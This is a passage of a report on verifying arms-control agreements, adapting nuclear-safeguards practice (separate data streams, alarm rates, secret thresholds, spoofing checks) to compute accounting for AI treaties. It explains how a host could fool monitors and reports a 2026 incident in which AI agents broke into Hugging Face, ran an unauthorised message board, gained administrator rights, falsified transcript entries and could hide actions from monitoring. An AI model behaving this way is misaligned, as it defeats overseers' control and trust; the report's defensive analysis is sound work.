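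Grouping training data by state makes confidentiality harder in one respect, because a model trained only on State A's records reveals more about A than a model trained on everyone's. The inspectorate would have to keep the individual models and their votes confidential. But a state that faces an alarm will want to see the evidence, including the vote margin. The inspectorate could disclose the total vote and how many models were trained on data from each of the other states, without revealing how any particular model voted.

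That disclosure would also help address State B's fair complaint that its rival, State A, helped define what counts as normal. Suppose the models vote 32 to 18 to flag B's activity, and A's data reached five of them. A could not have caused the alarm by falsifying its records, because a majority would remain even if all five votes were switched. If the vote was 29 to 21, switching five votes would reverse the result, so A could have caused the alarm and inspectors should not rely on the vote alone.

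Federated learning would let each state keep its records at home during training, but inspectors can't audit records they never receive. Cao and colleagues note that a malicious supplier can change any amount of its local data or tamper directly with the model updates it sends. Grouping by supplier would limit the damage to models trained on that state's data, but the inspectorate would need the state's help to retrain them after discovering false data.

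Before collection starts, the agreement should set consent terms that say whether a state's records may train models that judge other states, who may query those models and how long the inspectorate may keep the records. A right to withdraw consent is harder to design, because a state that could withdraw its records at any time might do so just as inspectors began to doubt them. The agreement could let a state withdraw records from future training while the inspectorate keeps a sealed copy as evidence. If 50 models vote, the inspectorate would lose five of them after a withdrawal, so it could honour the request without shutting down the monitor.

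## Running the monitor on separate streams of data

The isolation rules keep State A's records out of the monitor's tests and thresholds, but the operators can still influence the monitor through the data they send once it is in service. Inspectors can limit that influence by scoring State A's readings and their own separately, then comparing the two before combining them.

Suppose the agreement now covers 100 sites in ten states, including State A's 40, and every site has a sealed meter that reports daily. By noon each day, operators declare what type of work each site did the day before and send their own power readings. The inspectorate's software then collects the sealed meters' readings, checks the signatures and looks for gaps. It scores both sets of readings against the same declaration with the same version of the monitor, so any difference between the scores comes from the readings.

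Both scores depend on the operators' declaration, but this is less harmful than using copied labels in training, because in daily use the declaration is the claim inspectors are testing.

### Comparing before combining

In this example, the scores of ordinary days average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a score above 3 or below −3 raises an alarm. A high score may mean undeclared work at the site, and a low one may mean some of the machines have moved elsewhere.

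If the sealed meter's readings score 3.5 and the operators' readings score 0, their average is 1.75, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A host that can send ordinary-looking readings could suppress the alarm this way every day. Scoring the two streams separately preserves the alarm and also shows that the readings conflict.

| Operators' readings | Sealed meter's readings | Possible causes | Follow-up |
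|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | The declaration is true, or both meters miss the same cable | None, but the day stays in the pool for random audits |
| Ordinary | Alarm | Altered readings, or a fault in the sealed meter | Check the seal, signature and calibration at once, then visit the site |
| Alarm | Ordinary | A faulty operator's meter, a load that the sealed meter misses, or a host probing the monitor | Ask the operators to test their meter, and trace the cables |
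| Alarm | Alarm | Unusual but permitted work, a false declaration, or a mistake by the monitor | Ask what the machines were doing and confirm the answer independently |

When the two streams agree, the operators' data can add detail. A sealed meter might measure a whole building while the operators record each row of machines. If the rows add up to the sealed total, inspectors can use the breakdown to see where an unusual load came from. The breakdown still counts as a host record, because operators could shift power use between rows in their figures without changing the total.

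Combining different kinds of data is more useful than averaging readings from two power meters. *Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards* describes work at a Los Alamos facility where safeguards professionals train. To help validate declared activities, the researchers extracted features from each data stream, kept the most informative ones, and trained a classifier on them to recognise how the facility was operating. An inspectorate that did this with a host's streams would first need to compare them with its own data.

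### How many alarms come from chance

If scores follow the normal distribution, 0.27% of ordinary days fall more than three standard deviations from the average. Checking 100 sites every day at that threshold would produce about 99 false alarms a year, or roughly two a week. If one real violation a year also raised an alarm, only about 1% of alarms would be genuine.

Scoring both streams raises more alarms than scoring one, but fewer than twice as many, because both meters record the same unusual days. In State A's audit, ordinary power use varied by 50 MWh from day to day, and the random errors were 12 MWh in the inspectors' readings and 9 MWh in the operators'. If every site had those figures, about 61 site-days a year would raise an alarm on both streams, about 37 on only the inspectors' stream, and about 37 on only the operators'.

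Most of the 74 disagreements would be marginal, such as a score of 3.1 on one stream and 2.9 on the other. The paired difference separates these from serious ones. If inspectors also require the two readings to differ by more than 45 MWh, the audit's limit for a single day, chance would produce a one-stream alarm only about once a year across all 100 sites. An inspectorate with little time should therefore investigate the large disagreements first.

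Real alarm rates will probably be higher, because a normal distribution doesn't account for holidays, breakdowns and new customers at data centres. If 1% of ordinary days exceeded the threshold, a single stream would produce 365 alarms a year.

Testing weekly averages would reduce the load, because 5,200 tests a year instead of 36,500 would produce about 14 alarms by chance. Weekly tests are also better at detecting steady concealment. If a host adds 1.5 standard deviations to its power use every day, a weekly test has about an 83% chance of raising an alarm, compared with about 38% for a week of daily tests. But a host could hide a single day of heavy work in a weekly average, so inspectors need both tests. These figures assume that days are independent, and an error that persists all week, such as one from a badly calibrated meter, would not average out.

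### Keeping scores and thresholds from the host

When inspectors and the inspected state share an instrument, the state must submit its declaration before it sees the instrument's data. An inspectorate that uses a monitor has to apply the same rule to the monitor's scores, thresholds and alarms, and keep some of them secret even after the declaration.

Solodov, Farley and colleagues at Sandia reached a similar conclusion about software that analyses a plant's operating data. In *Anomaly Detection and Surety for Safeguards Data* (2019), they would keep the result inside the IAEA, because operators who saw it could change how they run the plant to hide what the analysis had exposed.

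Operators who learned each day whether the monitor had raised an alarm could find the threshold in about a week. Suppose the alarm sounds when power use is 150 MWh above the expected figure, and the operators know only that the threshold is between 0 and 300 MWh. They could try an excess of 150 MWh first, then halve the range each day. After seven days they would know the threshold to within about 2 MWh, apart from the disagreement between the two sides' meters. With 40 sites, they could try 40 different levels on the same day and find it to within about 7 MWh. If they saw the scores, they could work out the scale from a few ordinary days.

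Inspectors can't keep every alarm secret, because they have to ask about some of them. They could send their questions once a month and include an equal number of randomly chosen days, so a question would not reveal that the monitor had flagged that day. The random questions would also serve as audits. But if inspectors didn't ask about a day, the operators could still infer that it had probably passed the monitor.

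Varying the threshold would make that silence less useful. If the inspectorate secretly drew a new threshold for each site every month, between 2.7 and 3.3 standard deviations, a result from one site would be little help in predicting the next. Chance alarms on one stream would rise only from about 99 to 114 a year. The inspectorate should record each threshold when it draws it, so that nobody can later accuse it of choosing one to suit the result.

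Operators also consider some of their plants' operating data proprietary. Solodov and colleagues propose that the inspectorate analyse these data using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets two sides calculate a result without showing each other their data. In the version they sketch, one side decrypts the result and shares it with the other, so an inspectorate would have to decrypt the result itself and not share it. They also note that inspectors would need further proof that the data are real.

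### How hard it is to fake consistent data

A host that wants to hide an activity has to make its false readings agree with those of every other instrument that records it. If inspectors have authenticated even a few of those instruments, the host can falsify less without contradicting them.

Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) studied this at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*. They developed an algorithm to detect operations of interest in example data from a nuclear facility, then used machine learning to estimate how hard it would be to hide those operations with false readings and avoid detection, assuming that some of the operator's instruments were authenticated.

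Nearly all the electricity that a data centre's machines use becomes heat, which the cooling system carries away. Suppose inspectors authenticate the sensors on the cooling water and can calculate the heat to within 5 MWh a day. If the operators report using 80 MWh in a day when the true figure is 100, the calculated heat will exceed the reported electricity use by about 20 MWh, four times the measurement error. The operators could hide 5 MWh without much risk, but to hide 20 they would have to tamper with the cooling sensors or send some of the heat out another way.

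The same study design could help an inspectorate decide which instruments to authenticate first. The inspectorate could repeat the calculation with different sets of authenticated instruments and choose the set that leaves the host the least room to cheat. If the simulated host were poor at forging data, however, a cheap set of instruments would look safer than it is.

In *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities*, Suzuki and Burr apply checks for internal consistency to solution monitoring data, which track the liquid in a plant's tanks. At Rokkasho, inspectors' software already compares the volume leaving one tank with the volume arriving in the next, so a false reading from a single sensor stands out.

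A host that controls all the sensors could defeat such a check by changing all the readings together. If every sensor reads 2% low, a transfer of 100 litres between two tanks is recorded as 98 litres leaving one and 98 arriving in the other, so the figures still match. An authenticated sensor on one of the tanks would record 100 litres, which would not match the 98 recorded at the other. Consistent data are therefore good evidence against a fault or a clumsy forgery, but inspectors need at least one independent measurement to rule out a coordinated forgery.

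Operators could also record data from an ordinary week and replay it while the machines do something else. The replayed readings would look realistic because they are real measurements from an earlier time. Inspectors can search for repeated patterns in the small fluctuations, which should never match exactly from one week to another, and compare the readings with the sealed meter's.

An inspectorate could test which falsifications its checks would catch by inserting some into genuine recordings. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) describes this approach at METL, a test facility whose equipment includes electromagnetic pumps. The researchers chose 214 sensors and setpoints (target values for the controls) from 11,899 data points, altered the recorded data to simulate attacks, and ran several types of detector on the altered data.

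### Checking that the deployed monitor still works

An inspectorate also needs to know that the monitor running today is the one it tested. In *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning and Trust*, Schanfein and Rynes (2022) worry that an adversary could manipulate the remote data streams that AI systems and safeguards conclusions depend on. Their project at Idaho National Laboratory tests an algorithm's decision-making with a simple programming method, and is meant to let designers and users validate the data over time.

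One such test is to give the monitor the same recordings every day. If the inspectorate stores 50 recordings and the score each received on the day of release, the same model on the same hardware should reproduce those scores almost exactly. A larger change means that someone has altered the model, its settings or the software around it. Inspectors should mix the recordings with live readings, because an attacker who could recognise the recordings might run the original monitor on them and an altered one on everything else.

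This test can't detect a monitor that has become outdated. If State A's data centres installed new chips that use power differently, the monitor would still give the 50 old recordings the same scores but would make more mistakes on data from new days. To detect this, inspectors need to confirm what work the data centres did on some recent days and compare the monitor's error rate on those days with its rate at release.

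### Updating without letting the host back in

Retraining an outdated monitor on recent days that raised no alarm is risky, because passing the monitor's own test doesn't verify a day's data. A patient host could use automatic updates to change what the monitor classifies as ordinary.

Suppose that each week the monitor moves its expected daily power use for a site a tenth of the way towards that week's average. The operators keep power use 25 MWh a day, or half a standard deviation, above the expected figure. The expected figure then rises by 2.5 MWh a week, and the operators raise their power use with it. After a year, the site uses 155 MWh a day more than at the start. A monitor that still used the original expected figure would raise an alarm on more than half of days at that level. With weekly updates, the monitor would raise two or three alarms a year, compared with one at a site with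 honest operators.

Sealed meters would not prevent this, because the host changed the site's behaviour and every reading in the example is accurate. An update therefore needs evidence about what the machines were doing as well as proof that the readings are authentic.

Some detection methods have no fixed baseline to protect. Solodov and colleagues tested software that turns a series of readings into a string of letters and replaces repeated sequences with shorter symbols. Repeated stretches compress well, so one that compresses badly may be an anomaly. The method needs no labelled examples. But if operators ran covert work every night, that work would become one of the repeated patterns, so inspectors should compare recent data with an archive from before the host could have prepared.

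Requiring data and models to meet set conditions before each update would reduce the risk. An inspectorate could update the monitor once a quarter and train it only on data from days when the two streams agreed and inspectors had confirmed the work. The new version would have to pass the same independent tests as the original, including the staged violations, with a threshold chosen using the trusted set.

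The inspectorate should also keep a frozen copy of the first version, and an inspector should review any days that the copy flags but the new version clears. In the example, the expected power use would have moved by about 33 MWh after one quarter, which is six times the standard error of a 91-day average, so the change would be easy to see. A visit could establish whether the site had simply gained customers or was hiding something.

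Operators can also influence the monitor by explaining its alarms. If they explain ten alarms as maintenance and engineers respond by raising the threshold, the operators have changed the monitor without supplying any training data. The gate should apply to these changes too.

### When the independent data stop

All of this assumes that inspectors keep getting independent readings. In Iran, the IAEA has lost most of its own data since June 2025, and its reports show what an inspectorate can still conclude without that data.

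The IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily until Israel attacked several nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three facilities on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to undamaged facilities, but Iran gave them no access to the damaged ones and sent no reports on the nuclear material there.

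According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a February report to its Board of Governors, the agency had warned Iran that without access, reports and declarations it could not conclude that no declared nuclear material had been diverted. The agency did not find that Iran had diverted any, and it declined to give the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock. The stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which inspectors should normally verify monthly.

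The bombing was only part of the reason. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, the IAEA's board found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, citing Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared locations.

#### What satellites could and could not show

The IAEA turned to commercial satellite images, which showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium. They also showed activity at the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The agency used the traffic as grounds to request an inspection, but said that without access it could not confirm the nature and purpose of the activity at the damaged plants.

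Satellite images don't show what is inside a truck or a tunnel. Inspectors need to count and weigh containers and measure the enrichment to verify a stock of uranium. Satellites also couldn't help with a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, because the IAEA did not know exactly where it was. Images were better at showing damage to buildings. The IAEA used them in its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), to describe severe damage to a heavy water plant after further attacks that began in February.

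Those attacks stopped inspections again. In February, the IAEA could still confirm that two facilities it had visited were not reprocessing in late December. By June, it could not confirm the absence of reprocessing at either one, and the only site it had inspected since the new attacks was the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

By November, the IAEA was still "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, and its board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran replied that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening further attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the location of a further 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium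 was unknown. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, proposed a gradual return to inspections.

#### What a monitor should do with a gap

A monitor would keep producing scores after the independent data stopped, because the host could keep sending readings. If State A blocked the sealed meters but its operators' figures looked ordinary, a single combined score might show no problem for months. The inspectorate should show when independent data are missing, and withdraw its conclusion for that site if they are still missing after a period fixed in advance.

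The length of gap that inspectors allow in the data should depend on how quickly a violation could become serious. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's goal is to detect a diversion within one month. If a covert training run of six weeks would breach the agreement on data centres, inspectors might allow a gap of two weeks. A much longer limit would let a host complete most of the run unobserved, while a shorter one would turn ordinary meter failures into diplomatic incidents.

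Satellite images could fill part of the gap. Infrared images might show that a data centre was running, and perhaps roughly how hard, but not whether it was training a model or serving users. They could support a request for access, as at Isfahan, but they could not replace the sealed meter.

### Stating the conclusion without host data

The IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium stock shows how to report a conclusion that relies partly on data from the inspected state. The agency named its sources: information that Iran had provided by 12 June 2025, its own earlier verification, and estimates based on the facilities' past operating records. It also reported that it had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. A reader who distrusts Iran's records can therefore see that only 8 kg, about 2%, was unverified.

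This suggests that a monitor should report each conclusion twice, once using all the evidence and once without the host's data, as in these invented results for three of State A's sites.

| Site | Conclusion with all the data | Conclusion without State A's data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Work matched the declaration | Work matched the declaration |
| 12 | Work matched the declaration | No conclusion, because the sealed meter failed for 18 days |
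| 31 | One alarm, explained by maintenance | One alarm, unexplained |

Without the last column, all three sites would look equally well verified. Site 12 needs a working meter, and site 31 needs independent evidence that the maintenance happened, such as a supplier's invoice or a visit to see the new parts.

To remove the host's data, the inspectorate has to leave out State A's readings and rerun the analysis with models that were not trained on State A's records, a threshold derived from the trusted set, and no conversion figures supplied by the operators. If it uses voting, it can exclude State A's five models and count the remaining 45. The inspectorate keeps State A's declaration in the analysis because that is the claim being tested.

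The rule also protects the host. If the site looks ordinary without the operators' readings, inspectors should treat an alarm caused by those readings as a possible meter fault until they find other evidence. Otherwise, the host would risk an accusation every time its own meter failed, which would give it a reason to send less data.

A state might object that the second conclusion, based only on independent data, insults it by implying that its records are false. The inspectorate can answer by publishing both conclusions for every state, which would also show governments how much the agreement depends on trust. If 90 of 100 sites passed with all the data but only 50 passed on independent data alone, the members could decide whether to pay for more meters.

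### The host's right to contest a finding

Chance alone would produce about 39 alarms a year from the sealed meters' readings at State A's 40 sites, so an honest state needs a way to respond to alarms. Nuclear safeguards already let a state put its reply on the record. The *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) refers to an explanatory note, circulated by the IAEA as an official document, that gives Iran's views on the agency's latest report. IAEA reports also quote Iran's letters at length.

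Challenging a monitor's result is harder than challenging a measured weight, because the state can't check the calculation without seeing the model. The inspectorate could release the sealed meter's signed readings for the disputed days, which the operators could compare with their own. It could also let independent experts accepted by both sides rerun the monitor from its manifest and confirm the score and the threshold in force that day. The experts would report whether the inspectorate had followed its own procedure, without giving the state the model.

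A host could misuse this process by contesting many alarms to learn how the monitor works. The inspectorate could reduce that risk by disclosing details of each version of the monitor only after replacing it. A state facing a serious accusation shouldn't have to wait three months for the evidence, so the experts would need immediate access in those cases.

Operators should also be able to submit new records, such as maintenance logs or customers' job schedules. Solodov and colleagues want to use operators' safety and security data to show that an anomaly had an innocent cause. Their early prototype linked inventory reports, video and gamma-ray readings so that an inspector who saw a gamma-ray alarm could quickly find the footage that explained it. The video and radiation data came from test sensors, not from a host.

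These procedures can settle disputes about measurements, but not about whether the state has to allow the measurements. In November 2026, Iran argued that it had no obligation to accept full monitoring under threat of attack. Rerunning a model would not resolve that dispute, and the parties would have to negotiate it or refer it to a body that both accept. In the meantime, the inspectorate can report the state's argument and say that it can't reach a conclusion.

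## Applying the separation to agreements on AI development

At the start of December 2026, no international agreement on AI appeared to provide for inspections. The nearest thing was a channel, agreed in September, for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, the leading companies in both countries do not give their governments the information that the channel would need. After the November elections, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* described a treaty with China as something Washington might one day want to push for.

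Neither the United States nor China has an equivalent of the state authority that collects operators' figures under nuclear safeguards. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and China divides its oversight among several agencies. The main US centre for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Six American companies signed a White House accord in September that asks for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations and a board committee. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord as a one-page document with no enforceable federal requirements. If the United States had to declare its AI work today, the government would mostly repeat what companies had told it.

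Governments may leave out of a treaty whatever they will not let others inspect. In early 1963, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed that August did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

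### What a state would supply and what inspectors could collect

An early list, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. Five need no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require the state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two depend on design rules that make chips report their location or any forbidden use.

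A monitoring method that doesn't need the host state's consent can still depend on that state's data, so the table below classifies each kind of evidence by who could have altered it.

| Evidence | Source class | What it still takes from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Register of AI chips | Host record | Everything, unless inspectors compare it with chipmakers' sales |
| Declarations of what the chips are doing | Host record | Everything, since this is the claim under test |
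| Training logs | Host record, or signed host instrument if secure hardware signs them | The choice of what to log |
| Model files | Host record | The claim that these are the models in use |
| Location signals from chips | Signed host instrument | Custody of the chip and its secret key |
| Inspectors' count of chips on site | Inspectorate instrument | The list of sites and rooms |
| Power readings from a sealed meter | Inspectorate instrument | The cable plan, and the chips' efficiency if inspectors convert power into computation |
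| Readings from a jointly verified network tap | Joint-use equipment | The cable plan, and the meaning of encrypted traffic |
| Rerun of part of a declared training run | Host record | The program, the data and the saved copies of the model |
| Satellite images | Outside source | Little, although the host can hide buildings and heat |

Even an accurate count of the chips in a room does not tell an inspector how many the state has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability, would therefore build its list of chips from supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. It would also forbid more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside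 monitored sites. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade such searches, including shell companies, older chips, domestically made chips and underground data centres that pump their heat into a large body of water.

Inspectors could also locate chips by timing their replies to queries. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that answer signed queries from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. But if the host extracts the chip's secret key, another device near the server can answer in its place while the chip is used elsewhere.

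Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computation from its energy use, which requires a figure for the chips' efficiency. If the inspected state supplies that figure, the estimate depends on the state's data, as the waste measurements at Rokkasho did when inspectors multiplied an accurate neutron count by the operator's ratio. If State A claims that its chips do half as much work per unit of energy as they really do, the estimate falls by half even though the meter reading is correct. Inspectors could remove that dependence by testing a few chips themselves, chosen at random from the racks. Even then, Wasil and colleagues warn that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

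### Accounting for chip time

A chip, like a drum of uranium, can be in only one place at a time, and it can do only a limited amount of work in a day. Scher and Thiergart use these limits for what they call compute accounting, a material balance measured in chip-hours. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operators then show that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation.

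The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and draws 1 kW, including its share of the cooling. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes about 11,600 chip-days and 278 MWh. One of State A's data centres, using 100 MWh a day, would have about 4,200 such chips and could finish the run in under three days. It could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in 40 minutes. A two-week gap in sealed-meter data seemed tolerable when a covert run took six weeks, but one site could finish five banned runs in that time.

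The balance is also hard to close. State A's 40 sites together have about 5 million chip-days a month, and a banned run needs only 0.23% of that, or about three minutes a day on every chip. If the sites could train one model together, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of all chip time to rule out a banned run by elimination. Training in three-minute slices across 40 sites would probably be too inefficient to be practical, so the real requirement is looser. But Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training as a core difficulty of verification, and a host that planned to cheat would have a reason to pursue it.

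Random checks would need much less work. If inspectors could establish what the chips really did on 1,300 chip-days drawn at random from the month's 5 million, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the covert run. Rerunning that much work would take about 43 similar chips a month. But a rerun requires the host to hand over its program, data and saved models, and both sides need a computing centre that they trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

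They consider it more promising to restrict the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast links inside the group and only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. With the same illustrative chip, a group of 128 would need 90 days to complete a banned run, so it could finish only about 15% of one in a two-week gap. Inspectors would have to check and watch the cables, but they would need neither the host's records nor its code. A group could still complete a 10²² run within a day, so this approach protects the ban much better than it protects the lower threshold.

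Most of this is still theoretical. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though inspectors' physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Later experiments with chip power readings have shown that monitoring can work on small systems. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are confident that governments can constrain the most advanced AI work in ways that others can verify and audit, but no state has yet let another do so.

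### What METR could check at OpenAI

The closest existing practice is outside evaluators studying AI models with the developer's data. METR, an American nonprofit, has done the most of this work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before acting. In June, OpenAI gave METR a new model, a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire, on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal team approve what METR published. METR (2026) disclosed this condition at the top of its post.

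The best-documented case came a month later. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, examine the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days over three visits.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence for the investigation. OpenAI gave METR 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and METR sorted these into more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about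 $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, but took no payment. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts mattered more than any single transcript. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents used the board without taking part in the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found through a simple search for use of the board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express.

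METR tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small pieces missing. This is a good test that an inspectorate could copy. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could reveal a missing agent only if that agent's messages were still in the copy of the board.

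Other checks also relied on OpenAI. The transcripts did not give times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI attested that it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI also estimated that METR's copy of the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages on that system, which METR found plausible but did not investigate carefully.

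METR disclosed two weaknesses that nuclear inspectors don't face, because the agents themselves could alter the records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries about an agent's own actions, though all that METR found were small tests. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. An inspectorate should therefore note which people and which AI systems could have written to each record.

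The other weakness was the tool the inspectors used to read the transcripts. Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two that had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. In this report's terms, the inspectors relied on a host-supplied monitor, and their main protection against it was spot checks by hand.

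OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, told the newspaper was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. The investigation also did not examine how the motives behind the agents' misbehaviour arose from their training, a question METR had earlier urged such investigations to ask, according to The Decoder. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR stated that no redactions, apart from those noted in the text, had removed anything important to its conclusions.

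The investigators added that they knew while drafting that a harsh outcome might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings. An inspectorate backed by a treaty would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research, which does such evaluations, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer. This is close to the sequence in nuclear inspections, where the host makes a declaration and inspectors then check it.

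Two arrangements show how much the terms can vary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that OpenAI ran with METR and Redwood before the pledges. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives more of its terms.

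| Term | OpenAI pilot, 21 July to 11 August | Anthropic and METR, from October |
|---|---|---|
| People | Two researchers, accompanied on site | Six researchers with office space |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, on OpenAI's devices | Internal tools on a par with Anthropic's own risk teams |
| Withheld | Devices could not leave the building | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
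| Publication | A broad summary, with redactions that the evaluators could not disclose | METR's own assessments, with no company veto and narrow grounds for redaction, on which METR may comment |

In the pilot, the two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring system. A company's logs can therefore be incomplete without the company knowing, and an inspector who received all of them would miss the same actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public received only a summary of the 61 pages of findings given to OpenAI.

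On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

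Employee-like access solves part of the selection problem, because evaluators can search for records instead of waiting for the company to choose them. But it does not change the records' source class, so a log that OpenAI's or Anthropic's software wrote is still a host record when METR reads it inside the company's offices. To move the records into a higher class, evaluators would have to take part in how the company creates and signs its logs, and none of the published terms that these accounts describe give them that role. The companies also entered these arrangements voluntarily and can presumably end them.

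### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be in two places. If an operator removes 8 kg of plutonium, the stock is 8 kg short. A trained model is a file, and copying it leaves the original untouched, so no balance will show a loss. A hash lets inspectors recognise a copy they find but doesn't help them find it. A state may also hold a model that it never trained. Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside a data centre with strong security and close monitoring, but this covers only the models and sites that inspectors know about. Inspectors have to account for chips and electricity instead, so an agreement can limit training and large-scale use much more easily than possession.

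Inspectors have used 8 kg as the significant quantity of plutonium for decades, but the amount of compute that matters will change. The draft agreement predicts that better algorithms will make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable every year. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to prevent the same capability, and a run of that size would take one of State A's sites less than a day. The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research on algorithms. Inspectors would have to verify that restriction through interviews and whistleblowers, because no instrument can help. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might block its employees from contacting the inspectorate, and propose regular interviews in person. If officials can coach or threaten the people interviewed, the interview answers count as host records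 too.

Past AI work leaves little for inspectors to measure again. Enrichment leaves uranium particles that inspectors may still pick up years later by wiping a surface with a cloth, but a training run leaves a model file and whatever logs the operator kept. In the OpenAI case, the company moved to a fresh copy of its software store on 6 July and said the move erased earlier messages. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. Rerunning the work is the closest inspectors can come to measuring it again, but a rerun starts from the host's own files.

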